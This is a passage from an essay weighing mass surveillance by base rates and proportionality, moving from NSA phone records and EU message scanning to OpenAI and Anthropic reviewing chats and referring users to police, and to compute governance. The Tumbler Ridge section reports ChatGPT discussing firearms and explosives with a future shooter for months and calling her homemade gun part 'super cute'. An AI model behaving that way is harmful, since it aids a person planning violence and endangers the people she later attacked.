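|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion users, classifier alone | 990 | about 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
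| The same, after human review | about 940 | about 10,000 | 8.6% |
| 1 billion users, false-positive rate of about one in a million, no review | 990 | about 990 | 50% |
| 100,000 people with a base rate of one in 1,000, original classifier, no review | 99 | about 100 | 50% |
| The same, after human review | about 94 | about 1 | 99% |

The narrower search covers only 100 planners, so if they are among the original 1,000, it misses the other 900. It also requires a good reason to pick those 100,000 people, which might be a specific tip or a purchase of dangerous material. Selecting people by religion or nationality would mostly pick out those who have done nothing, and would also raise the equal treatment problem.

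Real systems may do worse than the example. Few people commit mass violence, so a developer has few genuine cases to test whether the classifier catches 99 per cent of them. The review figures assume that reviewers judge independently of the machine, but the research on facial recognition alerts suggests they may not. Scanning is also usually continuous. If the company repeated the scan every month and the errors fell on different users at random, it would flag about 12 million innocent people in a year.

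Mass monitoring may still work for some tasks. By the police's own count, the London cameras raised only about one false alert for every 300,000 faces. But their task is easier than the classifier's, because they compare a face with a photograph of a known person. Software that must infer what somebody intends to do has nothing so definite to compare with.

### What bulk phone records achieved

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Advisory panel calls for end to bulk collection of U.S. phone records* (2014), the NSA collected and stored nearly all American phone records so that it could search them in terrorism investigations. The records contained the numbers, times and durations of calls, but not what anyone said.

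In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency with access to classified material, published a review of the programme. Its members examined the cases in which the records had supposedly helped and asked what would have happened without them. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made "a concrete difference in the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation". Perez (2014) reported that the programme had helped identify one terrorist in seven years, and the board thought law enforcement would have found him anyway.

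Only three of the five members agreed with the report's conclusions, according to ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective*. The Daily Dot also found a reasonable counterargument in the report itself. Intelligence work is cumulative, so a programme might make a country safer without ever supplying the decisive clue.

Seven years is also a short time to judge protection against rare events. If a programme stopped one major plot every ten years on average, there would still be about a 50 per cent chance that it stopped none in seven. So the review doesn't prove that the records were worthless. But the government was asking for the call records of almost the whole population, and after seven years it couldn't point to one case in which they had been decisive. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

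Later in 2014, the same board did find another NSA programme valuable. Under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the agency collects the communications of selected foreigners outside the United States. The board counted about thirty cases in which the programme had provided the first lead to a previously unknown terrorist or plot. This fits the base-rate calculation, because the NSA starts with people it has some reason to watch. The two programmes aren't directly comparable, though, because Section 702 also gives analysts the content of messages, which tells them much more than a list of calls, and it collects Americans' communications with the targets.

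### What message scanning finds

Since 2021, temporary EU rules have allowed email and messaging companies to scan messages for child sexual abuse. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) evaluates this scanning in 2023 and 2024, using data from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for young people.

To find known images, a company calculates a "hash" of each picture, which works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of confirmed abuse images. Nobody can reconstruct the picture from its hash. The most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, can also recognise copies with small changes. An estimate based on testing puts its false-positive rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion.

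If the false-match rate is 1 in 50 billion, nearly all matches will be correct even when abuse material is very rare. Microsoft processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified more than 26,000 as abuse material, or about 2.7 per million. At that false-match rate, the expected number of false matches among all those items is about 0.2.

New images are much harder to detect, because software has to judge what a picture shows. The Commission cites a claim by Thorn, which makes detection tools, that its classifier can reach 99 per cent precision with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Both figures can be true only if at least about 9 per cent of the scanned material is abusive. That may be realistic for a test set, but the share in an ordinary mailbox is far lower. A false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 9.6 million false flags across Microsoft's 9.6 billion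 items. Even if the real amount of abuse material were ten times what Microsoft found, precision would be below 3 per cent.

The companies' own error figures look good at first, but they measure different things:

- Google's reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items that its hash matching flagged in 2024, or 0.5 per cent.
- At Yubo, 13 per cent of the flags for new images and grooming in 2024 turned out to be wrong, down from 20 per cent the year before.
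- Meta gives an error ratio of 0.12 per cent, but this is the share of its 1.5 million actions that it reversed after an appeal. A wrongly flagged user who didn't appeal counts as a correct detection.
- Microsoft said that it didn't have enough data to calculate a rate.

The German police figures are less favourable. In 2024 the police received 205,728 reports from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US organisation that passes on the companies' reports, according to the interior ministry, the federal criminal police and the commissioner against child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law and about 48 per cent were not. A Bundestag paper puts the relevant reports in 2023 at 89,336, about half of that year's total.

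The 48 per cent figure is not the scanning software's error rate. American companies report under American rules, and a picture they have to report may be legal in Germany. The reports also cover social media and gaming platforms, not only private messages. Even when the difference in law explains a report, a company has still sent someone's data to the police over something that wasn't a crime.

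Even relevant reports don't all become separate investigations. The head of the BKA said it had forwarded about 16,000 cases from the 2024 reports to the German states, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*, which also describes officers as overwhelmed by the volume. The drop from 106,353 reports to 16,000 cases is partly because several reports can concern the same user. In 2023, Sweden ran a national operation to deal with a backlog of unprioritised reports going back to 2018. Where there are too few investigators to handle the reports, more flags may not protect more children.

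The European Commission's total of identified children is useless as a measure of how many children the scanning has helped. Its table adds up to 22,473 children in 2024, but 19,344 of them are from Germany. BKA's *Keine Entwarnung* gives that same number for all minors who were victims of sexual abuse in Germany that year, whether or not the internet was involved.

Some of the smaller figures are more informative. Austria counted six children identified from more than 18,000 NCMEC reports in 2024. Sweden counted 118, up from 28 in 2023, though its count leaves out cases that never became police reports. Sweden also linked 14 convictions in 2024 to NCMEC reports, and 95 in 2023. Monitoring helped in these cases, and the benefit to a child whose abuse stopped is enormous. But the figures don't show how many of the children the police would have found by other means.

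Scanning also becomes less suitable as people move to encrypted services, where the company can't read the messages. NCMEC's reports about the EU from chat, messaging and email services fell from about 1 million in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024, a drop NCMEC attributes partly to encryption. An offender who knows about the scanning can also switch to an encrypted service to avoid it.

### Predictive policing

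Predictive policing software forecasts either where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. The best-known positive result is for places. According to Andrejevic, the researchers behind PredPol, a program used in Los Angeles, claimed that patrols in the areas it selected prevented 4.3 crimes a week, or 7.4 per cent, compared with about two in areas chosen by human analysts. The researchers had developed the product themselves, and they measured the reduction against the number of crimes that a model projected without the patrols.

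Independent evaluations have been less encouraging. *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* (Hunt, Saunders and Hollywood, 2014) compared police districts in Shreveport, Louisiana, that used forecasts with districts that did not, and found no statistically significant difference in property crime. The experiment was small, and some districts didn't carry out the programme as planned, so the evaluation could have missed a modest benefit.

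In 2023 the journalists Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu checked 23,631 forecasts that PredPol's maker had produced for Plainfield, New Jersey, in 2018. Fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below 0.5 per cent. Deterrence could explain part of this low rate, because a forecast counts as wrong when a patrol prevents the crime, but only if officers actually went to the places listed.

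*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a forecast about people, an early version of Chicago's "heat list". It compared 426 people on the list with similar people who weren't. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. This may be because officers used the list to look for suspects after a crime. If so, a programme meant to prevent violence mainly changed whom the police investigated.

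The evidence for suitability should be much stronger for forecasts about people than for forecasts about places, because a poor forecast about a person can send police to an innocent person's home, while a poor forecast about a place may send an officer to a quiet street for an hour.

### Necessity

A system that works may still fail the necessity test if something less intrusive would work as well. In December 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama concluded that the NSA could readily have obtained the useful phone records in time with conventional orders for particular records. If the group was right, bulk collection fails that test, however valuable those records were.

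The EU is having the same argument about message scanning. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, the old rules lapsed on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted 307 to 306 against extending them. In July, more members voted to reject a replacement than to keep it. But KOSMO's *Datenschutz vs. Kinderschutz* explains that rejection at that stage required an absolute majority of 360, so the new rules survived, with an exemption Parliament had added for end-to-end encrypted messages.

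The current law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, permits voluntary scanning until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Permanent rules are still under negotiation. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wants to limit searches to known images and specific users. It also insists on a judge's approval, according to Rudl (2026) in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*.

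The journalist Markus Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that the negotiators planned to finish on 8 December 2026 but still disagreed on the main points on 2 December. A leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council would also drop the explicit protection for encrypted messages from the voluntary scheme. The German Bar Association warned that this could allow scanning on users' devices.

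The Bar Association wants searches of private messages to require concrete suspicion, a judge's order and an identified suspect. Its president argues that mass surveillance isn't lawful just because companies carry it out voluntarily. This is a fair point from the user's position, since customers have no say in what the company decides.

Police need a suspect before they can carry out a targeted search. Without scanning, someone who shares abuse images privately may never come to their attention, which is why the BKA says that investigators lose leads when scanning stops. Victims' reports and undercover work can find some of these people, but probably not all. A measure fails the necessity step only if a less intrusive one would be about as effective. The Parliament's position therefore rests less on necessity than on the claim that the additional cases found by scanning don't justify scanning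 everybody, which belongs to the balancing step.

Necessity matters when choosing a technology. Hash matching reveals almost nothing about a message that contains no known image, while grooming detection has to analyse the text of ordinary conversations and makes far more mistakes. A company that wants only to stop known images from circulating does not need grooming detection. The European Commission asked companies for evidence on whether they scanned in the least intrusive way, but they sent none.

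From April until late July 2026, the companies had no legal basis for scanning, and this lapse may provide better evidence than any of the official tables. Researchers could compare the number of investigations and of children identified before, during and after the lapse. The comparison would work only if the companies actually stopped scanning, and the results may not be clear for some time because investigations are slow.

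### Balance

The last step compares things that have no common unit. The European Commission refuses to set a minimum number of rescued children above which scanning would be proportionate, because sexual abuse harms each child so severely. The refusal is understandable, but it makes the Commission's conclusion hard to test. The Commission writes that the data are "insufficient to provide a definitive answer" on proportionality, and then that "there are no indications that the derogation is not proportionate".

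Breyer, in *Chat control evaluation report*, calls this an argument from ignorance. He campaigns against the scanning, but he seems to be right on this point. Missing data can't show that a measure is proportionate, particularly when the companies and governments that want the measure failed to supply the data. Missing data can't show that it is disproportionate either, so the conclusion depends on who has the burden of proof. Because the scanning intrudes on people whom nobody suspects, that burden should fall on those who want to continue it.

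The acceptable precision depends on what happens after a flag. In the invented example, the flags include about 1,000 innocent people for every planner before human review and about 11 after it. Eleven to one might be good enough for a second reviewer to take a closer look, but it would be a terrible basis for arrests. Yet the reviewed flags would easily meet the hundred-to-one standard that Bostrom expects a frightened public to accept. Whether a possible catastrophe can justify such a standard depends partly on the risk of tyranny, which precision figures don't measure.

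Even a system without false positives does harm if it makes people say less or look up less. The best-known studies of this chilling effect use Edward Snowden's June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance as a natural experiment.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examines monthly views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects from January 2012 to August 2014. Views had been rising, but after the Snowden disclosures of June 2013 they dropped suddenly, by about 20 to 30 per cent depending on the calculation, and then continued to decline. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles didn't show the same pattern. Reading an encyclopaedia article about al-Qaeda is legal, and most readers are presumably students or people following the news.

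But page views don't show why people stayed away. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the disclosures, which would make the later fall look steeper. The data also can't be used to distinguish a nervous student from a would-be bomber, and deterring the bomber would count as a benefit.

In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2017), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker studied Google search data for 282 terms in 11 countries. They had people rate how likely each term was to get a user into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be if a friend found out about the search. After the disclosures, searches fell for terms rated likely to cause trouble with the government. Outside the United States, searches also fell for personally sensitive terms. This suggests that worry about surveillance can spread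 to subjects that don't interest intelligence agencies.

Because the study compares sensitive terms with others over the same period, a general change in internet use is a less likely explanation. But Google publishes relative search volumes, not the behaviour of individuals, so the study can't rule out that some users moved to another search engine. Both studies also concern people's reactions to discovering a secret programme. People might react less to monitoring that a parliament has openly debated, or they might react for longer because they keep being reminded of it.

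The results may not carry over to chatbots. A search for the name of a disease reveals much less than a long conversation about symptoms, fears and family, so people who know that a company scans such conversations and sometimes passes them to the police have more reason to hold back. But a chatbot feels private, and many users may never think about who else can read what they type. A study that only counted conversations could miss the effect, because people might keep using the chatbot but stop asking it about the things that worry them most.

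## What happens when AI companies monitor their users?

OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, search their users' conversations for signs of planned violence and sometimes report a user to the police. In such a report, called a referral, the company itself decides to pass on the user's data. A referral may be the first time the police hear of the person, whereas they already have a person or an account in mind when they demand data with a subpoena or a warrant.

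### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that the company first uses software to analyse what ChatGPT users write and how they behave. The tools include blocklists, hash matching, classifiers and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. Because the software may miss what a user meant, trained staff read the conversation around anything it flags and look for patterns in the user's behaviour over time. Reviewers may therefore read many harmless messages because of a single flagged one.

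The reviewer may dismiss the flag, find that the user broke OpenAI's rules, or send the case for deeper investigation. A user who breaks the rules on violence loses the account. OpenAI may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. It handles any appeal itself. In the most serious cases, investigators assess the risk with "structured criteria" that OpenAI doesn't spell out. If they find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. It doesn't explain how soon an attack must be to count as imminent, how likely it must be to count as credible, how much of the conversation it gives the police, or whether it tells the user about the referral.

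According to CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, ChatGPT directs suicidal users to crisis lines, and OpenAI doesn't automatically involve the police, out of respect for the users' privacy. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may get an alert if reviewers see possible signs of acute distress, but the parents can't read the conversation.

Anthropic's procedure seems broadly similar, though the available description comes from a Florida arrest report, not from the company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* summarises the report, which describes a search for key phrases and threatening content. Depending on the severity of the content, human reviewers then read the chat and decide whether to tell the police.

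OpenAI does not say how long it keeps flagged chats or its reviewers' notes. It evidently keeps some of them for at least eight months, because in February 2026 it could still apply its new criteria to an account it had banned the previous June. Keeping chats for a long time helps investigators see patterns, but it also means that a conversation nobody thought worth reporting can become reportable when the criteria change.

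### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations and about a dozen employees reviewed them, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. Some thought the messages pointed to a real attack and wanted to alert the Canadian authorities. Others doubted that the case met the standard for a referral. OpenAI's leaders decided against a referral, and the company banned her account.

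Van Rootselaar kept using ChatGPT. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which draws on material from her chat history, reports that she repeatedly discussed building and using firearms with it between June 2025 and February 2026. She also discussed explosives, suicide methods and fantasies of mass shootings. In September she uploaded a photograph of a gun part she had made and marked with her name, and the chatbot called it "super cute".

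On 10 February 2026 she shot dead her mother and her 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to the town's secondary school, where she killed a member of staff, five children aged 12 and 13, and finally herself. At least 25 other people were injured.

The public learned of the banned account 11 days later, from the Wall Street Journal. Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting, and on 26 February its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Evan Solomon, the minister responsible for AI. O'Leary (2026) said that in June the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which its threshold required. She also disclosed a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company found this account only after the shooter's name became public.

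O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be about to commit violence without discussing the target, means or timing. Under the new criteria, the company would refer the account it had banned in June. She promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of returning users, and regular checks on the thresholds for automated flags.

The published wording has changed too. In 2025, as quoted by Futurism, OpenAI wrote that it "may" refer cases involving "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others". By April 2026 it wrote that it does notify the police, and it had dropped the words "serious physical". It isn't clear whether the company meant anything by that omission. But reviewers who no longer need a target, a method or a date have to rely more on their impression of the user, so they will refer more people who are only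 fantasising.

OpenAI began working on the new criteria with experts "several months" before the letter, so probably before the shooting. If the looser criteria were already in force, the company could have rechecked the accounts it had banned for violence under the old criteria, but O'Leary mentions no such review.

The second account may be a more serious failure than the decision in June, which has drawn most of the public argument. As far as anyone outside the company knows, the June conversations were descriptions of violence. By the autumn, Van Rootselaar was showing ChatGPT parts for a real weapon. That might have met even the old threshold if a reviewer had seen it together with the earlier chats. The ban may have made it harder to see them together, because it split her history between two accounts that OpenAI failed to connect.

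Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The local police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over concerns about her mental health, and had once temporarily removed firearms. A report from OpenAI might have given them a reason to go back and search, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

### Cases that did not end in a shooting

Warning signs look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting, describes a meeting in the summer of 2025 at which OpenAI staff reviewed about ten cases to set criteria for reporting users. OpenAI had reported a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting. But it had not reported a Texas teenager who spent hours using ChatGPT to act out an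 attack on his school and uploaded a map of the building and pictures of himself holding a gun.

The Texas case sounds at least as alarming as what is publicly known of Van Rootselaar's first account, yet as far as OpenAI's employees know, the Texas teenager hasn't hurt anyone. One harmless outcome doesn't prove that the decision was right. The comparison shows how hard the reviewers' task is, because they have to distinguish between two teenagers whose chats look much the same, and few people who write such things go on to kill (the base-rate problem again).

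At the meeting, the investigators wanted to report far more users. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly in line with the views of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The company has also pointed to the distress that unannounced police visits cause young people and their families. That concern is reasonable, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to raise it, because it depends on users confiding in its product.

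### Arrests after chats with Claude

According to the arrest report, a woman in Lee County, Florida, told Claude on 26 September 2026 that she would "shoot up" the sheriff's office. The next day she allegedly mentioned a new gun. Anthropic's reviewers reported her, and police detained her at home without incident. She described the chats as a diary. Court records list a felony charge, dated 30 September, of making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or an act of terrorism, and an arraignment set for 2 November. When Tom's Hardware reported the case in October, Anthropic had not commented publicly on it.

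The Florida statute covers threats that someone sends, posts or transmits so that another person may view them. People don't usually think of writing in a diary as sending it to someone. If a court decides that a chat with Claude qualifies, it might be because Anthropic's staff can read it, in which case the monitoring would be part of what made the chat an offence. Prosecutors could reply that Anthropic's privacy policy warns users about disclosure. The charge concerns the threat itself, so even a conviction wouldn't prove that she was going to carry it out.

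Two other cases date from August. In San Antonio, Texas, police acting on an FBI tip arrested a 22-year-old man over questions in a chat with Anthropic's AI about a shooting at a nearby elementary school. In San Francisco, a user told Claude that he had bought a rifle and threatened Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anthropic notified the police, who neither arrested nor charged him. It seems reasonable to let a company report threats against its own staff, but in a case like this one, the people who judge the threat's credibility work for the person threatened.

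Anthropic has published two different standards for giving data to the authorities. Under its privacy policy of 10 September 2026, the company may hand over data when it honestly and reasonably thinks this is needed to stop "serious harm" to people or property. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 gives a narrower test for emergency disclosures, "danger of death or serious physical injury to a person". A user's plan to burn down an empty warehouse could meet the first standard but probably not the second. Neither phrase requires the harm to be imminent, although OpenAI's threshold does.

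The two standards may not contradict each other, because the narrower one appears in a report about police requests. If so, the police must show a danger to life when they request data in an emergency, while Anthropic can volunteer the same data over a threat to property. The company may well be stricter in practice, but users can't tell. The report lists no emergency requests for those six months and leaves out the referrals that Anthropic makes on its own initiative.

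### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI reported in *Community safety report and new protections for teens* (30 October 2026) that it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of the year. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) points out that the company gave no breakdown by place or outcome, no figure for any earlier quarter, and no way to check the number.

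By comparison, OpenAI was referring about 15 to 30 cases a year in the summer of 2025, according to an unofficial figure in Mint. If both figures count the same thing, the rate has risen more than 25-fold. The looser criteria presumably explain some of the increase. Better detection, more users and fear of another lawsuit could also have contributed, and we can't separate their effects using a single total.

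ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals amount to about one per million users, or fewer. OpenAI therefore isn't reporting everyone who writes a violent story. But we can't judge the precision of its referrals, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many of those 200 people the police considered dangerous, or how many had done nothing more than alarm a reviewer.

OpenAI says its referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as evidence. Rijo (2026) looked at both in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. One concerns a farmer in Brazil who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT how he might murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic tag and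 an order to stay away from his son.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what the man typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators didn't see replies that could matter a great deal, for instance if the chatbot had suggested the scenario or if both sides had treated it as fiction. The case also can't be one of the 200, which is awkward for OpenAI. Counting back 54 days puts the arrest at around 20 June, before the third quarter began.

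The other report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. That referral may have been justified, but it doesn't fit HeadTopics' *Southport Inquiry* well, which describes all 200 referrals as concerning credible and imminent attack planning. HeadTopics also misdates the Tumbler Ridge shooting to January, so its description of the referrals may be its own mistake. In another Florida case, OpenAI told the FBI about a man who had written to ChatGPT in March about killing his former girlfriend. He pleaded guilty in August to charges including written threats to kill, and received eight years' probation.

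OpenAI counts government requests for data separately. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives the figures for the first half of 2026. OpenAI published the figures for the previous six months along with the number of requests that led to disclosure. "Content" means what users and the chatbot wrote.

| Type of request | Received, July–December 2025 | Led to disclosure | Received, January–June 2026 |
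|---|---|---|---|
| Non-content | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Content | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests of all three kinds combined more than doubled, from 309 to 794. Governments asked for content 146 times in six months, while OpenAI made more than 200 referrals in the following three months. So OpenAI now seems to volunteer information about its users more often than governments demand to read their chats. Police in the United States normally need a warrant from a judge to get the content of someone's communications, but no judge reviews a referral before the company sends it.

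Reports of child sexual abuse are far more common than referrals about violence. OpenAI made 126,597 between January and June 2026, or about 700 a day, though several can concern the same user. Unlike referrals about violence, these reports go through an intermediary, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which OpenAI says reviews them before sending them to the police.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of bans or any error rates. Without those figures, an outside auditor would find the reports hard to use.

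### Refusing to answer, or ending the chat

A company can also make violence harder without reporting anyone. CNA's *OpenAI to limit weapons information for teens on ChatGPT in violence-prevention push* lists the measures OpenAI announced on 30 October. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even when nothing suggests that they mean harm. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users of all ages will get less detail about past mass attacks.

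These measures fare better than referrals on the proportionality test because their mistakes do much less harm. Abruptly ending a novelist's chat is annoying, but it doesn't send armed police to their home. The measures also seem to have plenty of room for improvement. According to HeadTopics, the think tank Tech Against Terrorism found that ChatGPT refused only 48 per cent of requests for information on launching terrorist attacks, compared with 80 per cent for other models, though such percentages depend heavily on which requests the testers choose.

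The new limits on teenagers require more monitoring, because OpenAI has to work out who is a teenager, partly from how people behave on ChatGPT. Adults mistaken for children can correct the error by proving their age to another company, the age-verification firm Persona. OpenAI is also developing "safety summaries", which should help ChatGPT to recognise risks that become clear only over time. They currently cover self-harm and harm to others, but OpenAI says it may explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety. False positives could be more of a problem there, because people more often have legitimate reasons to ask about viruses and software flaws than about hurting someone.

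### Should companies have a legal duty to report?

Families of the Tumbler Ridge victims have filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting. On 21 September 2026, British Columbia and the local school board also sued the company and Altman, in a federal court in California according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Their complaint alleges that the company's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police. The province wants OpenAI to pay for rebuilding the school and for mental-health services, and to release the chat logs, according to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*.

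All eight claims in the complaint rest on California law. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) stresses that the claims are untested and that no court has applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, but his apology doesn't establish that the law required him to.

The case for a legal duty is easy to understand. OpenAI had information that the police lacked, some of its staff recognised the danger, and calling the police would have taken very little effort. Without a legal duty, each company sets its own threshold for reporting and can change it at any time. Canadian ministers told OpenAI at their meeting that no community should have to go through this again, and O'Leary agreed.

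Britain's Southport Inquiry is examining similar questions. It is a public inquiry into the murder of three girls at a dance class in July 2024, and its second phase covers people fixated on violence and the role of the internet. The inquiry considered a list of more than 30 mass-casualty cases, with over 70 deaths in total, in which attackers had allegedly used AI. Brian Fishman, who leads OpenAI's policy on strategic risks, said the number of cases involving ChatGPT was unsurprising because so many people use it. The list supports stronger safeguards in the models, but it is weaker evidence for a duty to report, because someone who asks a chatbot for a map before an attack may never write anything a reviewer would recognise as a threat.

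Axel Rudakubana, the Southport murderer, had been referred three times to Prevent, the British counter-terrorism programme. The inquiry's first phase found that he "could and should have been" stopped. The authorities had received reports about him but failed to act on them, and in Tumbler Ridge the police had already been to the house. A duty to report more people would do little to fix this kind of failure, and might make it worse if officers had more files to read.

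At the same inquiry, YouTube's head of UK public policy, Alexander Rawle, said that the police would be "inundated" if YouTube reported all the hate speech it removes, according to LBC's *Police would be 'inundated' if YouTube reported all hate speech, inquiry hears*. The inquiry's barrister was sceptical. Rawle has a point about hate speech, but a company can report the few users who seem about to kill someone without reporting all the hate speech it removes.

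When OpenAI described its referrals to police in 2025, Futurism questioned how the company would work out where a user was and how it would deal with "swatting", in which someone makes a threat in another person's name so that armed police raid that person's home. A chatbot account may not belong to the person named on it, and companies would have less time to check if they faced penalties for failing to report threats.

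The NYU Center on Tech Policy has suggested a middle way, summarised in the Social Science Research Council's *Between 998 and 911*. Human reviewers would refer credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence. The company would decide how to respond to content that is worrying but not clearly illegal, and might direct the user to 988, the American crisis line. OpenAI dropped its own requirement that threats be specific after concluding that it had been too strict, and under the NYU proposal Van Rootselaar's first account might again have fallen below the referral threshold. Her photographs in the autumn would have been a stronger case for referral.

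### What therapists and banks must report

The best-known duty to warn also comes from California. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go, nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This could mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California later limited the therapist's liability to serious threats against a victim who can reasonably be identified.

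The comparison with therapists works best when there is a particular person to protect, as in the case of the Florida man and his former girlfriend. It works less well for Tumbler Ridge, unless the unpublished chats turn out to name the school or the family. A therapist has also met the patient, can ask what a remark meant, and can arrange further treatment, while OpenAI's reviewers have only the text. But that text is an exact record of what the user wrote, possibly over many months, which no therapist has.

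Therapists worry that patients who expect to be reported will stop talking about violence, or stop coming. Chatbot users might also go quiet, and then the chatbot can't help them and reviewers won't notice them. But a therapist hears only what patients choose to say, while an AI company would have to search everyone's conversations to find the dangerous ones. If the duty to report covered only what reviewers had already seen, it could even encourage companies to review fewer conversations. To prevent that, lawmakers would have to require the search as well, which would make voluntary mass monitoring compulsory.

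American banks already have a duty of that kind. They must monitor transactions and file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit, usually within 30 days of noticing a suspicious transaction. They don't have to believe that the customer is guilty. The law protects them from lawsuits over a report but can punish them for failing to file one, so it is safer to report when in doubt. They file millions of reports a year.

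An AI company under the same rules would probably behave the same way. That may be tolerable for bank transfers, because most reports sit in a database until an investigator needs them, but the police can't wait a month to act on a report of a possible school shooting. They would have to visit far more people, most of them harmless, and some of those visits would go badly. An intermediary that screened reports first, as NCMEC does for child abuse, could reduce the number of visits, but it would need to work within hours and would collect the violent thoughts of a great many people in one place.

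Banks must also keep their reports secret from the customer, because a warning would give a money launderer time to move the money. If AI companies had to follow the same rule, a person they wrongly reported might never find out why the police had come, or even that a file existed.

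## Can AI development be monitored without monitoring the public?

AI companies search the conversations of hundreds of millions of people to find a few dangerous users. A government that is more worried about what the companies are building can start with the data centres where they train their models. An inspector can learn a good deal about these buildings from their locations, power lines and suppliers, without reading anybody's messages.

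### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models. Outsiders can detect a large training run because it needs a physical site and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell the chips. And regulators can count the arithmetic steps, called floating-point operations or FLOP, to estimate roughly how capable the model will be. An algorithm is much harder to control because a researcher can memorize it and take it to another country.

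Chip production is also concentrated. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) puts the number of relevant factories in the dozens. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits.

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, assuming it runs at 40 per cent of its peak. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in about a month, while a single chip would need almost 800 years. But the EU relies on the figures that developers report, and Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to check such figures.

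### From electricity meters to off switches

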